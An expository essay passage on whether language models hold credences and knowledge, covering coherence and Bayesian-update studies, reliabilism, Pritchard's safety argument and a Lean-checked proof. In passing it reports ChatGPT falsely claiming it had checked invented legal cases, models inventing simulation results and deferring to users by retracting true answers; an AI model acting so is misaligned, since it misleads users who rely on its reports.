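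The experiment also presented the same decision in different ways. The model might be told that it should act if the probability is above a third, that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it is betting one point to win two. All three call for action above a probability of one third, where the expected gain from acting, (1/3) × 2, equals the expected loss, (2/3) × 1. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet. The strongest models treated the three versions nearly alike.

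Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that models have beliefs. But it would be odd for a model that merely produced plausible text for each prompt separately to give 16 different kinds of response that fit a single degree of belief. The results are good evidence that capable models have something that functions partly as a credence, at least in decisions of this kind.

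### Coherence between conversations

A bookmaker can exploit anyone whose credences break the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5. Those probabilities make 60p a fair price for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 50p a fair price for one worth £1 if it doesn't. If the model buys both, it spends £1.10 and is certain to get back only £1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

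Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in forecasts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. They tested whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to 1, whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability, and whether a narrower event ever got a higher probability than a broader one that included it. When they asked the related questions in separate conversations, nearly every model broke nearly every rule more than half the time. When they asked the questions in one conversation, Gemini broke the rules in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma in one of 30.

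In a single conversation, a model can see its earlier answers and choose numbers that match them. So these models seem able to apply the rules of probability, but they don't start each new conversation with a settled set of credences. The models were forecasting uncertain events, such as a film's future rating on Rotten Tomatoes, and may be more consistent about established facts. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, larger models more often gave consistent answers to different questions about the same belief.

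A model can also give consistent answers without holding a stable belief. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game in which a model secretly picks an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The model may contradict itself, but it may also switch to a different object that fits all its answers so far, and the other player would never notice. But a model can more easily lose track of a secret choice made at the start of a game than of a fact that appeared in thousands of training documents.

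People's credences aren't perfectly coherent either, but we don't conclude that people have none. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) observes that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that don't form a consistent probability distribution. A model's incoherence is a better reason to doubt that it has a credence of exactly 0.95 than to doubt that it believes anything.

### Response to evidence

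A credence should rise with evidence for a proposition, fall with evidence against it, and stay the same when the evidence is irrelevant. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether this holds for two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They added texts to questions on science, trivia and school mathematics. Some texts contained a correct explanation, half of it, a version with its sentences changed to conflict with the truth, or an explanation of something else. Others, called "coincidental", gave the right answer for bad reasons, such as a guess or a vague memory. They measured confidence by asking the models for it, by token probabilities and by repeated sampling.

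GPT-4o's average stated confidence on 200 science questions was as follows:

| Text added to the question | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73% |
| Correct explanation | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| Half of the explanation | 0.948 | 82% |
| Explanation plus some conflicting sentences | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| Conflicting sentences only | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| Explanation of something else | 0.861 | 70% |
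| Right answer for bad reasons | 0.902 | 88% |

GPT-4o was more confident when given a correct explanation and less confident when given conflicting sentences, as it should have been. But irrelevant text lowered its confidence even more than conflicting text did. The coincidental texts made GPT-4o more accurate but slightly less confident, which seems sensible if its confidence reflected how bad the reasons were. But when Kim and colleagues measured confidence by token probabilities or repeated sampling, coincidental texts tended to raise it.

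In mathematics, conflicting text raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 0.74 to 0.931, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. Each confidence figure is for whatever answer the model gave that time, so the rise doesn't prove that it failed to respond to evidence. If the text led the model to change its answer, it may have been right to become less confident in the old answer and more confident in the new one. A better test measures confidence in the same proposition before and after the model sees new evidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) does this with pairs of sentences that make a given hypothesis more or less likely.

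In a separate test, Kim and colleagues varied the strength of the evidence. Both models' stated confidence was higher when the supporting text came from a reputable source rather than an anonymous post, or described a controlled experiment rather than a casual observation. However, all the evidence favoured the correct answer, so the test could not show whether strong evidence against an answer lowers confidence more than weak evidence does.

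Bayes' theorem also specifies how much credences should change. For two rival hypotheses A and B and some evidence E,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

Bayes' theorem implies that a clue three times as likely under hypothesis A as under hypothesis B should triple the ratio of a model's credence in A to its credence in B. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared the changes in credence that the theorem requires with those that models from five families made. The two were more closely correlated in larger and more capable models. *Hearsay or Fact?* reports a correlation of 0.906 between this measure of coherence and the logarithm of a model's size. A model could still score perfectly if all its changes were half as large as they should be, because correlation ignores scale.

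Filbry and colleagues also measured the size of the changes. In one test, a model had to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, and they compared its final probabilities with those implied by its own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. In another, it had to classify invented proteins from experimental results, with all the relevant probabilities supplied. Models that had to answer immediately were far off after a few pieces of evidence. When they could reason first, they solved the simpler protein problems almost exactly, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own estimates for up to ten questions about animals. On protein problems too complicated for an exact formula, models without tools sometimes made up results of simulations they hadn't run. With access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and got close to the right probabilities.

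The protein problems show that models can calculate with Bayes' theorem, but a student can do that without ever applying it to her own opinions. The animal game is better evidence about credences because the model supplied the probabilities itself.

### Several numbers for one answer

Even if a model has a credence in an answer, it may be unclear what the credence is. Suppose someone asks "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and the model's probabilities for the next token are 0.70 for "Yes", 0.06 for "Absolutely", 0.10 for "No", 0.12 for "Probably" and 0.02 for irrelevant words such as "triangle". Different methods then give different results:

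| Method | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.70 |
| Probability of "Yes" and its synonyms | 0.76 |
| The same, as a share of all yes and no answers | 0.88 |
| Share of repeated samples, using only the likeliest tokens | 1.00 |

Keeling and Street reject the first three methods. Counting only "Yes" leaves out other ways of agreeing. Including synonyms for "Yes" is not enough, because the model also gives some probability to words that mean neither yes nor no, so its credences in a claim and its negation would not add up to 1. Dividing the probability of the yes answers by the total for yes and no answers fixes this, but it ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of writing "Yes" with a 12% chance of writing "Probably". Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can also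 change all these probabilities.

The last row depends on top-p, a common setting that restricts sampling to the smallest group of likely tokens whose combined probability passes a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, "Yes" is the only token left, so the model appears completely certain. Keeling and Street suggest a cut-off of 1, which keeps every token. But they think nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match the model's credence in it, even with the best settings. The model's stated confidence is also sampled, so it is no more direct a measure of credence.

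We have no theory of credence in a language model comparable to our theory of temperature, so when two measures of credence disagree, we can't judge which is more accurate as we could with two thermometers. Smolin and Wilder work around this by treating each response as an imperfect measurement of the same hidden number. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other responses over 90% as well as all the available responses together did. For the small Qwen models in Ghosh and colleagues' study, by contrast, stated confidence was almost unrelated to the other measures. However, Smolin and Wilder use the stated probabilities to set the scale of the hidden number, so if a model always overstated its confidence, their estimate of its credence would also be too high.

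It is also unclear whether a credence belongs to the model or to a single conversation with it. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, begin reasoning about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for each case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Two conversations with the same model can therefore have different credences, much as two people with the same education can.

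"The model's credence" is a reasonable phrase for a capable model in a particular conversation, as long as the writer explains how they measured it. It is much less clear that a model has a single credence across all its conversations.

### If there is no belief

If the sceptics are right and the model with the hundred answers believes nothing, it doesn't know any of the 95 true answers, since on the usual view knowledge requires belief. It doesn't have a high credence in them either, and "95% confident" describes only its outputs. In Russell's scheme, the answers would not even be probable opinion, and the five false ones would be false sentences rather than errors.

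Users can still learn from such a model. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, imagines a bored museum visitor who remarks, to sound clever, that the village in a Monet painting shows both "stasis and change". A companion looks closely at the painting, sees that this is true, and so learns something about it, although the visitor was bullshitting. Landes thinks people can learn from a language model in the same way, as long as they can check what it tells them. A programmer can learn whether a model's code works by running it, and the film club can learn who directed *Fight Club* by looking up the model's answer.

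Landes's advice is cautious, since a traveller can learn from a timetable without checking it. If users know that a model is right 95% of the time on questions like theirs, its answer can justify a credence of about 0.95, whether or not the model has any credence itself. Whether they also know that Fincher directed *Fight Club* depends on what knowledge requires of their own belief, given that its source is wrong one time in twenty.

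## Whether a reliable answer that could easily have been wrong is knowledge

Reliabilists hold that whether a belief is justified, or is knowledge, depends on how often the process that produced it leads to true beliefs. So they think a source can be wrong one time in twenty and still produce knowledge the other nineteen times. Of the main theories of knowledge, reliabilism is probably the most favourable to language models, since the believer doesn't have to be able to give reasons. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, grants that models are reliable but denies that anyone can gain knowledge just by trusting them, because he thinks their answers could too easily have been false.

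### Ramsey and Goldman

Ramsey, in *Knowledge* (1929), counted a belief as knowledge if it was true, certain and "obtained by a reliable process". He thought memory might be such a process, because a causal chain connects an event to a person's memory of it. In a passage reprinted in Information Philosopher's *Alvin Goldman*, he added that any other beliefs along the chain must also be true. Like Russell's rule about false premises, this requirement excludes a model's correct answer about the time zone of Texas's capital if the model reached it by taking Houston to be the capital.

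Ramsey meant full belief by "certain", and this condition is harder for a model to meet. Tang (2025) recounts in *Ramsey's Reliabilism* that Ramsey had asked in 1926 how confident someone should be that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, if that person always thinks the same way about yellow toadstools. He answered that the confidence should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. By this rule, a model that is right 95% of the time should have a credence of 0.95, which is not full belief. Together, the two passages imply that such a model could have knowledge only by being more confident than it should be.

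Alvin Goldman built a full theory of justification on reliability in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that he started from the observation that wishful thinking and hunches often lead to false beliefs, while careful perception and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. He proposed that beliefs of the second kind are justified because they are formed in ways that mostly lead to true beliefs. The share of true beliefs has to be well above half but need not be 100%. If the model with the hundred answers has beliefs at all, Goldman's theory can treat all hundred as justified, including the five false ones. The 95 true answers are then candidates for knowledge, although a reliabilist still has to exclude Gettier's cases.

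Laurence BonJour objected with the story of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is one. One day Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified even though the power that produced it is reliable. A language model answering from memory may be in Norman's position if it has no evidence about its own record. The reliabilist Jack Lyons replies that a belief reached without inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. Norman's power doesn't seem to have developed that way. A model's ability to name film directors came from long training, so by Lyons's standard it may be closer to eyesight than to clairvoyance.

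Philosophers who have applied reliabilism to AI have mostly asked what the *user* can know. Billy Wheeler, as described in Iizuka's *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024), argues that some machines can give testimony and that people can form justified beliefs from it if the machine is reliable. Jennifer Lackey holds that a listener can gain knowledge from reliable testimony even if the speaker lacks it. In her best-known example, pupils learn about evolution from a creationist schoolteacher who teaches it accurately without believing it. Ernest Sosa is stricter about instruments such as thermometers, requiring that the instrument be reliable in the situation and that the user have some good reason to assume so, such as having seen it work before. On any of these accounts, a user could learn from a model even if the model itself knows nothing.

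### Which answers to count

Reliability is the proportion of a process's results that are correct, so measuring it requires deciding which process to count. Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* made this difficulty famous in 1998. When someone believes that there is a computer in front of them, the process they used could be described as vision, vision in good conditions, or vision in good conditions at that exact place and time, which are the examples in PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism*. These types of process may have different success rates, and reliabilism doesn't specify which rate counts.

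The hundred answers show that the choice can matter a lot. Suppose again that 80 of the questions are about famous films and 20 are about obscure ones, and that we want to know whether the model reliably formed a particular true answer about an obscure film.

| Answers counted | Share that are true |
|---|---|
| All the model's answers | 95% |
| Answers about films of any kind, given with 95% confidence | 95% |
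| Answers about obscure films | 79% |
| Answers to this one question, if the model always gives the same one | 100% |

If knowledge requires 90% accuracy, the model knows who directed the obscure film according to the first two rows but not the third. The last row can't be used to distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess, because a model that always gives the same answer to a question scores 100% if the answer is true and 0% if it is false. With a class that narrow, every true answer would be knowledge.

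Grouping answers by confidence at least uses a fact about the model, but answers grouped this way can be well calibrated even when they ignore relevant evidence. Tang describes a weather forecaster in Bali who knows that it rains there on 70% of days and so announces a 70% chance of rain every day. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, though she ignores each day's conditions. Tang proposes that a credence is justified if it matches the objective probability of being right on the grounds the person used, and if the person has no fuller grounds that would give a different figure. A model that can tell famous films from obscure ones has fuller grounds than its overall record, so its credence of 0.95 about an obscure film would be unjustified and should be about 0.79.

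Users face the same difficulty when they judge a chatbot's reliability. P. D. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* (2025) argues that it makes no sense to quote a single percentage of true answers for chatbots, because the figure varies with the product, the topic and the wording of the prompt, and engineers may change the model between conversations. Engineers deal with this by stipulating the conditions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of failure-free responses over a stated number of future tasks, in stated domains and operating conditions. This definition is sensible for someone deciding whether to buy a model, but another buyer can state different domains, and whether the model knows something shouldn't depend on a buyer's choice of domains.

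Reynolds (2026) makes a more principled suggestion in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. He would describe the process by the routes through which facts can reach the answer, such as records, measurements and tests, and he would fix the description before looking at the results. If a system is described as "one that answers medical questions reliably", people may trust it on everything medical. Describing it as "one that answers from retrieved guidelines" predicts that it will do well on what the guidelines contain and badly on what requires examining the patient. A description is justified by how well it predicts success on new questions. This narrows the choice considerably, though two descriptions might predict equally well and still give different reliability figures for a particular answer.

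### Reliable but unsafe

Pritchard thinks no success rate would settle the matter, because knowledge requires something else. His argument has four steps:

1. A source can be reliable without being safe, meaning that its answers are mostly true but could easily have been false.
2. Knowledge requires safety.
3. Generative AI is reliable but unsafe.
4. So someone who believes an answer only because generative AI gave it does not know it.

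The conclusion concerns users, but Pritchard also denies that models understand or believe what they write, so he would deny that models have knowledge even if their answers could not easily have been wrong.

Pritchard illustrates the first step with a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. Nobody would trust it, but a skydiver has good reason to refuse any parachute that fails once in a hundred jumps, with or without near misses. Pritchard says that skydivers carry a reserve parachute to make failure a remote possibility, not because the main one has a low success rate. But the reserve also greatly improves the odds, since if each parachute fails independently one time in a hundred, both fail one time in ten thousand.

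To separate safety from reliability, we have to compare cases with the same failure rate. Imagine two crates of a hundred parachutes, each containing one that will fail. In the first crate, all hundred have Pritchard's flaw, and 99 of them only just open. In the second, 99 are sound and the other has been sewn shut. A skydiver choosing blindly has no reason to prefer either crate. But once the choice is made, a skydiver with a sound parachute from the second crate is never close to disaster, while everyone who jumps with a parachute from the first crate is. So Pritchard is right that reliability and safety are different. We can't tell from the 1% failure rate which crate we have, and we can't tell from a model's 5% error rate whether its correct answers could easily have been wrong.

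For the second step, Pritchard returns to the lottery. The ticket-holder doesn't know that her ticket has lost, because it would have won if a few coloured balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because such papers take great care to print the right numbers. He asks anyone still unconvinced to imagine an acquaintance tearing up their ticket after thinking about the odds. Most people would be appalled, but that is weak evidence about knowledge, because tearing up an unchecked ticket destroys something of value. The contrast with the newspaper is more persuasive, and safety explains it better than any probability threshold can.

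Stephen Hetherington rejects the link between knowledge and safety, arguing in a published exchange with Pritchard that knowledge can include luck. Orestis Palermos has suggested that reliability could bring safety with it if we understand reliability as more than a statistic. Pritchard is sceptical but says his argument concerns only statistical reliability. A reliabilist who follows Palermos could accept the second step and still credit models with knowledge, provided their success comes from a stable ability rather than a lucky streak.

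### Whether "Paris" could easily have been wrong

The third step is the weakest. Pritchard's evidence is that models hallucinate, by which he means they present false information as fact, sometimes with invented sources. He infers that even their true answers could easily have been false. That follows if a model is like the first crate of parachutes, with every answer only just coming out right, but not if it is like the second.

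Kalai and colleagues' account of errors suggests that models should often be wrong about rare facts, such as a stranger's birthday, but not about the capitals of countries. A model's answer that Paris is the capital of France could have been false in two ways. France might have had a different capital, but governments seldom move capitals, and if France had moved its capital, the training text would have been full of the new one's name. Or the model might have named another city, but so many documents agree on Paris that small changes in the training data would have made no difference.

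A defender of Pritchard could point out that a model usually picks its words at random. Asked for the capital of France at a temperature of 1, it might have a one-in-a-million probability of saying "Lyon", and it would say so if a single random number came out differently. Pritchard can't dismiss this possibility as improbable, because he thinks a lottery win could easily happen despite the odds. But he counts a newspaper's report of the lottery numbers as safe, even though a typesetter's finger can slip. He would need to explain why the misprint is a remote possibility and the stray "Lyon" is a close one. In any case, a stray word threatens the user's knowledge more than the model's. Somebody who knows the capital of France may still say "Lyon" by a slip of the tongue, and a listener who trusts them will be misled.

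Pritchard has better evidence from images. Changes to a few pixels, too small for people to see, can make a model describe a picture completely wrongly. If a tiny change in the input would have produced a false answer, the true answer does look fragile. But researchers usually find such changes by searching for them, and a model's true answer about a photograph that nobody has tampered with may not be one that could easily have been wrong. Researchers can test, fact by fact, whether a model's answer stays the same after small changes to the question.

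Judging safety answer by answer, which seems natural if it varies so much between answers, runs into trouble with necessary truths. The number 84 could not have been prime, so a belief that it isn't prime could not have been false, even if the believer decided by tossing a coin. Defenders of safety therefore usually ask whether the same method could easily have led to a false belief on this question or a similar one. The coin could easily have led to a false belief about 83, which is prime. But deciding which questions are similar enough means choosing a reference class again. "Paris" looks safe compared with answers about other capitals, and unsafe compared with everything the model might say.

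The same choice arises for the user. Someone who believes whatever the model writes uses one method for capitals and birthdays alike, and that method often fails. But someone who believes both the accurate lottery results and the worthless horoscope on a newspaper page can still learn from the results that a ticket has lost. By that standard, a trusting user can learn from a model that Paris is the capital of France but not that a stranger was born on 4 May, even if the model happens to have the date right. The user may well be unable to tell which of the two beliefs is knowledge. That is a good reason to be careful, but most theories that use a safety condition don't require people to know that their beliefs are safe.

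### What a retraction shows

Pritchard's claim about safety rests on an account of why models make mistakes. Human experts go wrong because they are confused or want to deceive. He observes that a model usually takes back a false statement as soon as the user objects, whereas a confused expert would not give in so readily and a liar would insist. He concludes that the model was never concerned with truth, and he calls this "epistemic indifference", a phrase he borrows from the historian Johan Fredrikzon.

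Much depends on which other answers the model would withdraw when challenged. If it withdraws false answers but stands by true ones, the challenge has prompted it to correct a mistake, as we would want from an honest expert. If it withdraws true answers just as readily, it is deferring to the user. Reynolds points out that training on people's ratings can make a model respond very accurately to what raters approve of, in which case its answers track approval rather than truth.

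Models don't always retract, either. Magnus recalls two American lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it couldn't access. Pritchard asks why a deceptive model wouldn't "double-down" when challenged, and this one did. A single exchange with an old model doesn't show that ChatGPT was a liar, but it does show that easy retraction isn't inherent to the technology.

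A source's motive may not matter much. A careless source that is almost never wrong about capitals is a safer guide to them than a conscientious one that often mixes them up. Reynolds attributes confident errors to the relevant facts having no route into the model's answer. On his account, the remedy is to supply that route rather than to improve the model's attitude. Unlike indifference, this explanation predicts that giving a model access to records will reduce its errors about what the records contain but do little for questions that call for a fresh measurement.

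### Checking an answer

Pritchard thinks people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI, as long as they don't simply trust it. A user who looks for errors and checks the answer against something independent can form a safe belief.

Iizuka has a simple model of what such a user gains. Let a be the share of the model's answers that are true, and let b be the probability that the user judges an answer correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The probability that an accepted answer is true is

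ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

If a model is right only 60% of the time and a user judges its answers correctly 90% of the time, 93% of the answers the user accepts are true. From our hundred answers, the same user would accept on average 85.5 true ones and 0.5 false ones, so 99.4% of the accepted answers would be true. The user would also reject an average of 9.5 true answers. If a user judges no better than chance (b = 0.5), the answers they accept are no more likely to be true than the model's answers overall.

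People can easily overestimate b. They often judge a stranger's claim by whether it sounds expert, which works tolerably well for human speakers, since those who can talk like physicists usually know some physics. Magnus warns that this connection doesn't hold for a language model, which can write like a physicist whether or not the physics is right. Iizuka also doubts that people's filters, which developed for human speakers, will detect whatever signs of error a machine gives.

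So a check has to depend on the fact itself. Reynolds lists what this requires of an *arrangement*, his term for a model together with the tools, records and people that can affect its output. The fact has to be able to reach the arrangement, which must be able to detect a mismatch between the fact and the answer. The check must not merely repeat the model's own error. The mismatch has to be specific enough to show what needs changing, and the correction has to arrive in time to change the answer. An arrangement that meets all these conditions has *corrective control*. A thermometer with an independent monitor that sounds an alarm whenever the reading drifts lacks corrective control if everyone ignores the alarm.

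Many familiar precautions fail one of these conditions. Asking a model the same question twenty times may just repeat the same mistake. A second model may share the first one's errors, and Reynolds proposes measuring how often it does so on questions the first gets wrong. A search tool with an out-of-date index supplies outdated facts, even though it appears to check the answer. A programming agent that runs its code and reads the error messages has a much better check.

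Reynolds distinguishes these live corrections from inherited ones. Teachers, editors and scientists corrected many of the texts that models learned from, and training can preserve the effects of those corrections. But a fixed model cannot respond to events after its training unless someone or something tells it about them. His example is a statement that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. If the figure comes from a calibrated instrument, a change in the sample would have changed the figure. A model with no access to the sample might write the same sentence because similar reports contain such numbers.

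He doesn't make live correction a condition of knowledge, and requiring it in every case would be a mistake, since nobody has to look up the capital of France each time to know it. Inherited correction may well be enough to make an answer about a settled fact safe. It usually isn't enough for a prime minister's name, a share price or the lead in a sample, where live correction can determine whether an answer that happens to be true is knowledge.

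### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

Mathematics is the only field where a check can make a claim almost certain. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he had found with Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof down to the rules of logic. There was no paper to read, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

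One day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) It certified that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid.

Lean code can fail to state the theorem it is meant to prove. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the Lean statement is false. Buzzard also found that for about 38 of 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code, the code doesn't state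 the paper's main result. The statement was easier to check for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

Checkers can be wrong too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. So did a slightly outdated copy of nanoda, a checker written by someone else in a different programming language. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson compared a second checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only to find that it won't start either. He knew of no case where a second checker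 had caught an error that the first had missed. Soon afterwards, a search with an OpenAI system found more bugs in Lean's main checker, and nanoda caught all of them.

By November the Lean community had stronger tools. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. A version in another language followed, in case the compiler was at fault. Both accepted Alpöge's proof, as did Lean's own checker and several others. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checkers also accepted a 76,000-line version that Anthropic's staff and Claude posted five days later. For the result to be wrong, all of these programs would have to have missed an error in the same proof.

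None of this depends on how confident Claude was, since the checkers' results would have been the same whether its credence was 0.1 or 0.999. Without the checkers, a model's confidence would have been poor evidence, judging by how overconfident ChatGPT was in Khaitan and colleagues' test on open conjectures.

The example also shows why safety has to cover answers to similar questions as well as the answer given. The Riemann hypothesis is a necessary truth, so a model that had answered "it's true" years ago, because most mathematicians thought so, could not have been wrong about it, but it still didn't know. The Mertens conjecture, another claim connected with prime numbers, agreed with every calculation anyone had made, and in 1985 two mathematicians proved it false. Relying on the available evidence could therefore easily have led the model to a false belief about a similar question, whereas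 a false proof of either conjecture would almost certainly have failed the checks.

Mathematicians who rely on those checks now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, even though nobody can yet explain the whole proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces the proof to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. If Claude believes anything, and if it saw Lean accept the finished proof, it had much the same grounds as the mathematicians do. But those grounds were in the project's files and test results, not in the model. In a new conversation without those files or web search, the same version of Claude would probably answer that the Riemann hypothesis is an open problem.

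## How to test for knowledge rather than correct answers

No tool like Lean can check most claims, so researchers usually test what a model knows by counting its correct answers. A lucky guess then earns as much credit as an answer the model worked out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of grading teaches models to guess when they are uncertain, because guessing raises their scores.

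Many tests of factual knowledge ask a model to complete a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". If it writes "Berlin", researchers conclude that it knows the capital. But as Fierro, Dhar and colleagues point out in *Defining Knowledge* (2024), the same model may write "Hamburg" after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called".

### Five definitions of knowledge

Fierro and colleagues adapted five standard philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and suggested how to test for them. They count a model as believing a proposition p if it has high confidence in p compared with the alternatives. Their five definitions are as follows:

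| Definition | A model knows p if and only if | Philosopher cited |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true and the model believes p in a demanding sense | Crispin Sartwell |
| Justification | p is true, the model believes p, and it can give a rationale for p | Robert Nozick |
| Sui generis ("of its own kind") | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Timothy Williamson |
| Virtue | p is true, the model believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | Linda Zagzebski |
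| Prediction | the model probably knows p, and probably knows the relevant things that follow from p, by the true-belief definition | J. L. Austin |

The demanding sense of belief is meant to exclude guesses, on the grounds that a guess stands alone while a belief comes with others. It has three conditions:

1. The model believes p.
2. The model believes every q that follows from p.
3. The model believes nothing that implies that p is false.

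Nobody meets the second condition if we take it literally. Every mathematical theorem follows from any proposition, since the proposition can't be true while the theorem is false. To meet the condition, anyone who believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria would have to believe every theorem, including those nobody has thought of. In practice, researchers can only test a sample of consequences.

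The tests follow from the definitions. For true belief, researchers measure the model's confidence in p, in a sample of what follows from p, and in statements that conflict with it. The prediction test does the same but covers only relevant consequences and allows a few failures. For justification, researchers also trace the belief to a training document that clearly states p, or to sound reasoning from established facts. The virtue test is the most ambitious because it requires evidence that the model can distinguish reliable training documents from unreliable ones and got its answer from the reliable ones. Fierro and colleagues advise against the sui generis definition because if a model knows whatever it states, knowledge is no different from belief.

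Some lucky answers would still pass the justification test. If a typing error in an article happens to change the wrong director's name to the right one, a model trained on that article passes because it was trained on a document that clearly states the truth.

### Does Llama know that platypuses are mammals?

To illustrate the tests, Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, about platypuses. It correctly answered that they are mammals, have fur and lay eggs. But when asked whether mammals lay eggs, it answered no. If platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't, platypuses aren't mammals. This contradicts the model's first answer, so it failed the true-belief test.

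The model passed the justification test. When asked to explain step by step, it gave the defining features of mammals, matched them to platypuses and listed how platypuses are unusual. It also passed the prediction test, because most of its related statements were true. So whether this model knows that platypuses are mammals depends on the definition of knowledge, even though everyone agrees on what its answers were.

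The failure is weaker evidence than it looks. "Mammals don't lay eggs" is normally a generalization that allows exceptions, just as people who know that penguins can't fly still say that birds fly. Llama wrote that platypuses lay eggs instead of bearing live young "like most other mammals", so it apparently treated them as an exception. A better test question would have been whether *any* mammals lay eggs.

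The passes are also weak evidence, because a handful of questions can't establish a rate of 95%, the threshold Fierro and colleagues suggest as an example for the prediction definition. They present the case as a simple illustration and recommend larger samples.

### Whether the definitions match the philosophers

Several of the definitions differ from the theories they come from. Fierro and colleagues attribute justified true belief to Nozick and write that Gettier challenged his definition, but Gettier's article appeared in 1963 and Nozick's theory in 1981. As Reynolds notes, Nozick's conditions are about what would have happened in other circumstances. Roughly, a person knows p only if they wouldn't have believed p if it had been false, and would still have believed it if the situation had been slightly different and p had still been true.

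Fierro and colleagues describe Williamson as holding that truth is relative to the agent, and their formal version of his view drops factivity, the rule that whatever is known is true. Williamson insists on that rule, so their objection that sui generis knowledge collapses into belief applies only to their own version of it.

The true-belief definition is stricter than the quoted passage from Sartwell, who says that anyone who believes Goldbach's conjecture must have *some* related beliefs. That is much less than believing everything that follows from the conjecture. The quoted passage from Austin is about trusting other people's testimony and doesn't mention prediction.

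Their virtue definition is too weak, because it requires only that a belief be true and properly motivated. Zagzebski describes a judge who follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man, perhaps because someone fabricated the evidence. Then somebody secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man. Zagzebski denies that the judge succeeded *because* of his virtue. But if he cared only about the truth, his belief that the man before him is guilty still meets the definition.

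The tests are still useful for checking whether a model's beliefs fit together. But failing the "Nozick" test is not the same as failing Nozick's conditions, which would make a good test themselves. Researchers can test for them by changing the facts to see whether a model's answer changes accordingly, and by changing irrelevant details to see whether the answer stays the same.

### A survey from 2024

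Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated a plain-language version of each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). Counting 1 and 2 as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement, the main results were:

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
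| Justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Sui generis | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Virtue was the philosophers' favourite, and it is also the definition that researchers least know how to test.

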